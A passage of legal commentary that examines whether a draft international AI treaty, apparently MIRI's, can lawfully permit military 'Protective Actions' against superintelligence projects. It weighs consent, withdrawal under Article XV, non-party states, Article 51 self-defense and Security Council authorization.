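Scher and his colleagues offer weak precedents. They cite the Security Council's powers under Chapter VII, which individual states do not have. They also cite Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. Neither the United States nor Israel has defended Stuxnet as lawful, and large groups of states condemned Israel's June attack. These cases show that states sometimes attack weapons programs, but not that other states accept a right to do so.

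For states that join the treaty, consent is a better basis than self-defense. Corn and Jensen list consent first among the exceptions to Article 2(4), and a state can consent in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

Article XII does not quite contain such consent, however. It authorizes parties to act, and the others promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate for it. A party whose data center was struck could argue that it had waived its right to complain but had not consented to the strike. The drafters could fix this with an explicit clause, but it would be harder to settle whether advance consent still holds if the state objects at the time of the strike, which lawyers dispute. A government that still agreed to the strike could switch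 the site off itself, so the clause would matter only when the government had changed its mind.

Withdrawal raises the same problem. A party may leave on twelve months' notice, but under Article XV it remains subject to Protective Actions afterward. States can agree to duties that outlast a treaty, but permission to bomb that a state can never take back comes close to signing away the protection of a peremptory rule, which states cannot do. The drafters cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still faced sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions and did not authorize force.

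A state that never joins is in an even stronger position. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outsider without its consent, so an outsider cannot be in "violation" of the draft's limits on training, although Article XII uses that word for non-parties too. The parties' promise not to call a strike aggression binds only the parties. They also cannot expand the right of self-defense in Article 51 by treaty, because the UN Charter prevails over members' other treaties. If B stayed out, the treaty would not make A's strike any less unlawful, unless the law on self-defense had changed.

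A treaty could help establish a new rule allowing preventive strikes on AI programs if nearly every state joined. Scher and his colleagues want global participation, and a treaty with 180 parties that described strikes on superintelligence projects as self-defense would be far better evidence of such a rule than three attorneys general endorsing Bethlehem's list. The remaining states would still object, and a treaty among a small coalition would not be enough to establish the rule.

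A simpler route is through the Security Council, which could declare the development of superintelligence a threat to the peace and authorize force against a project anywhere, whether or not an attack was imminent. A treaty led by the United States and China would already have removed two of the likeliest vetoes, though they would still need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain. The MIRI draft treats an appeal to the Council as something to try before acting alone, but the Council's authorization is the soundest legal basis available for a strike on a state outside the treaty.
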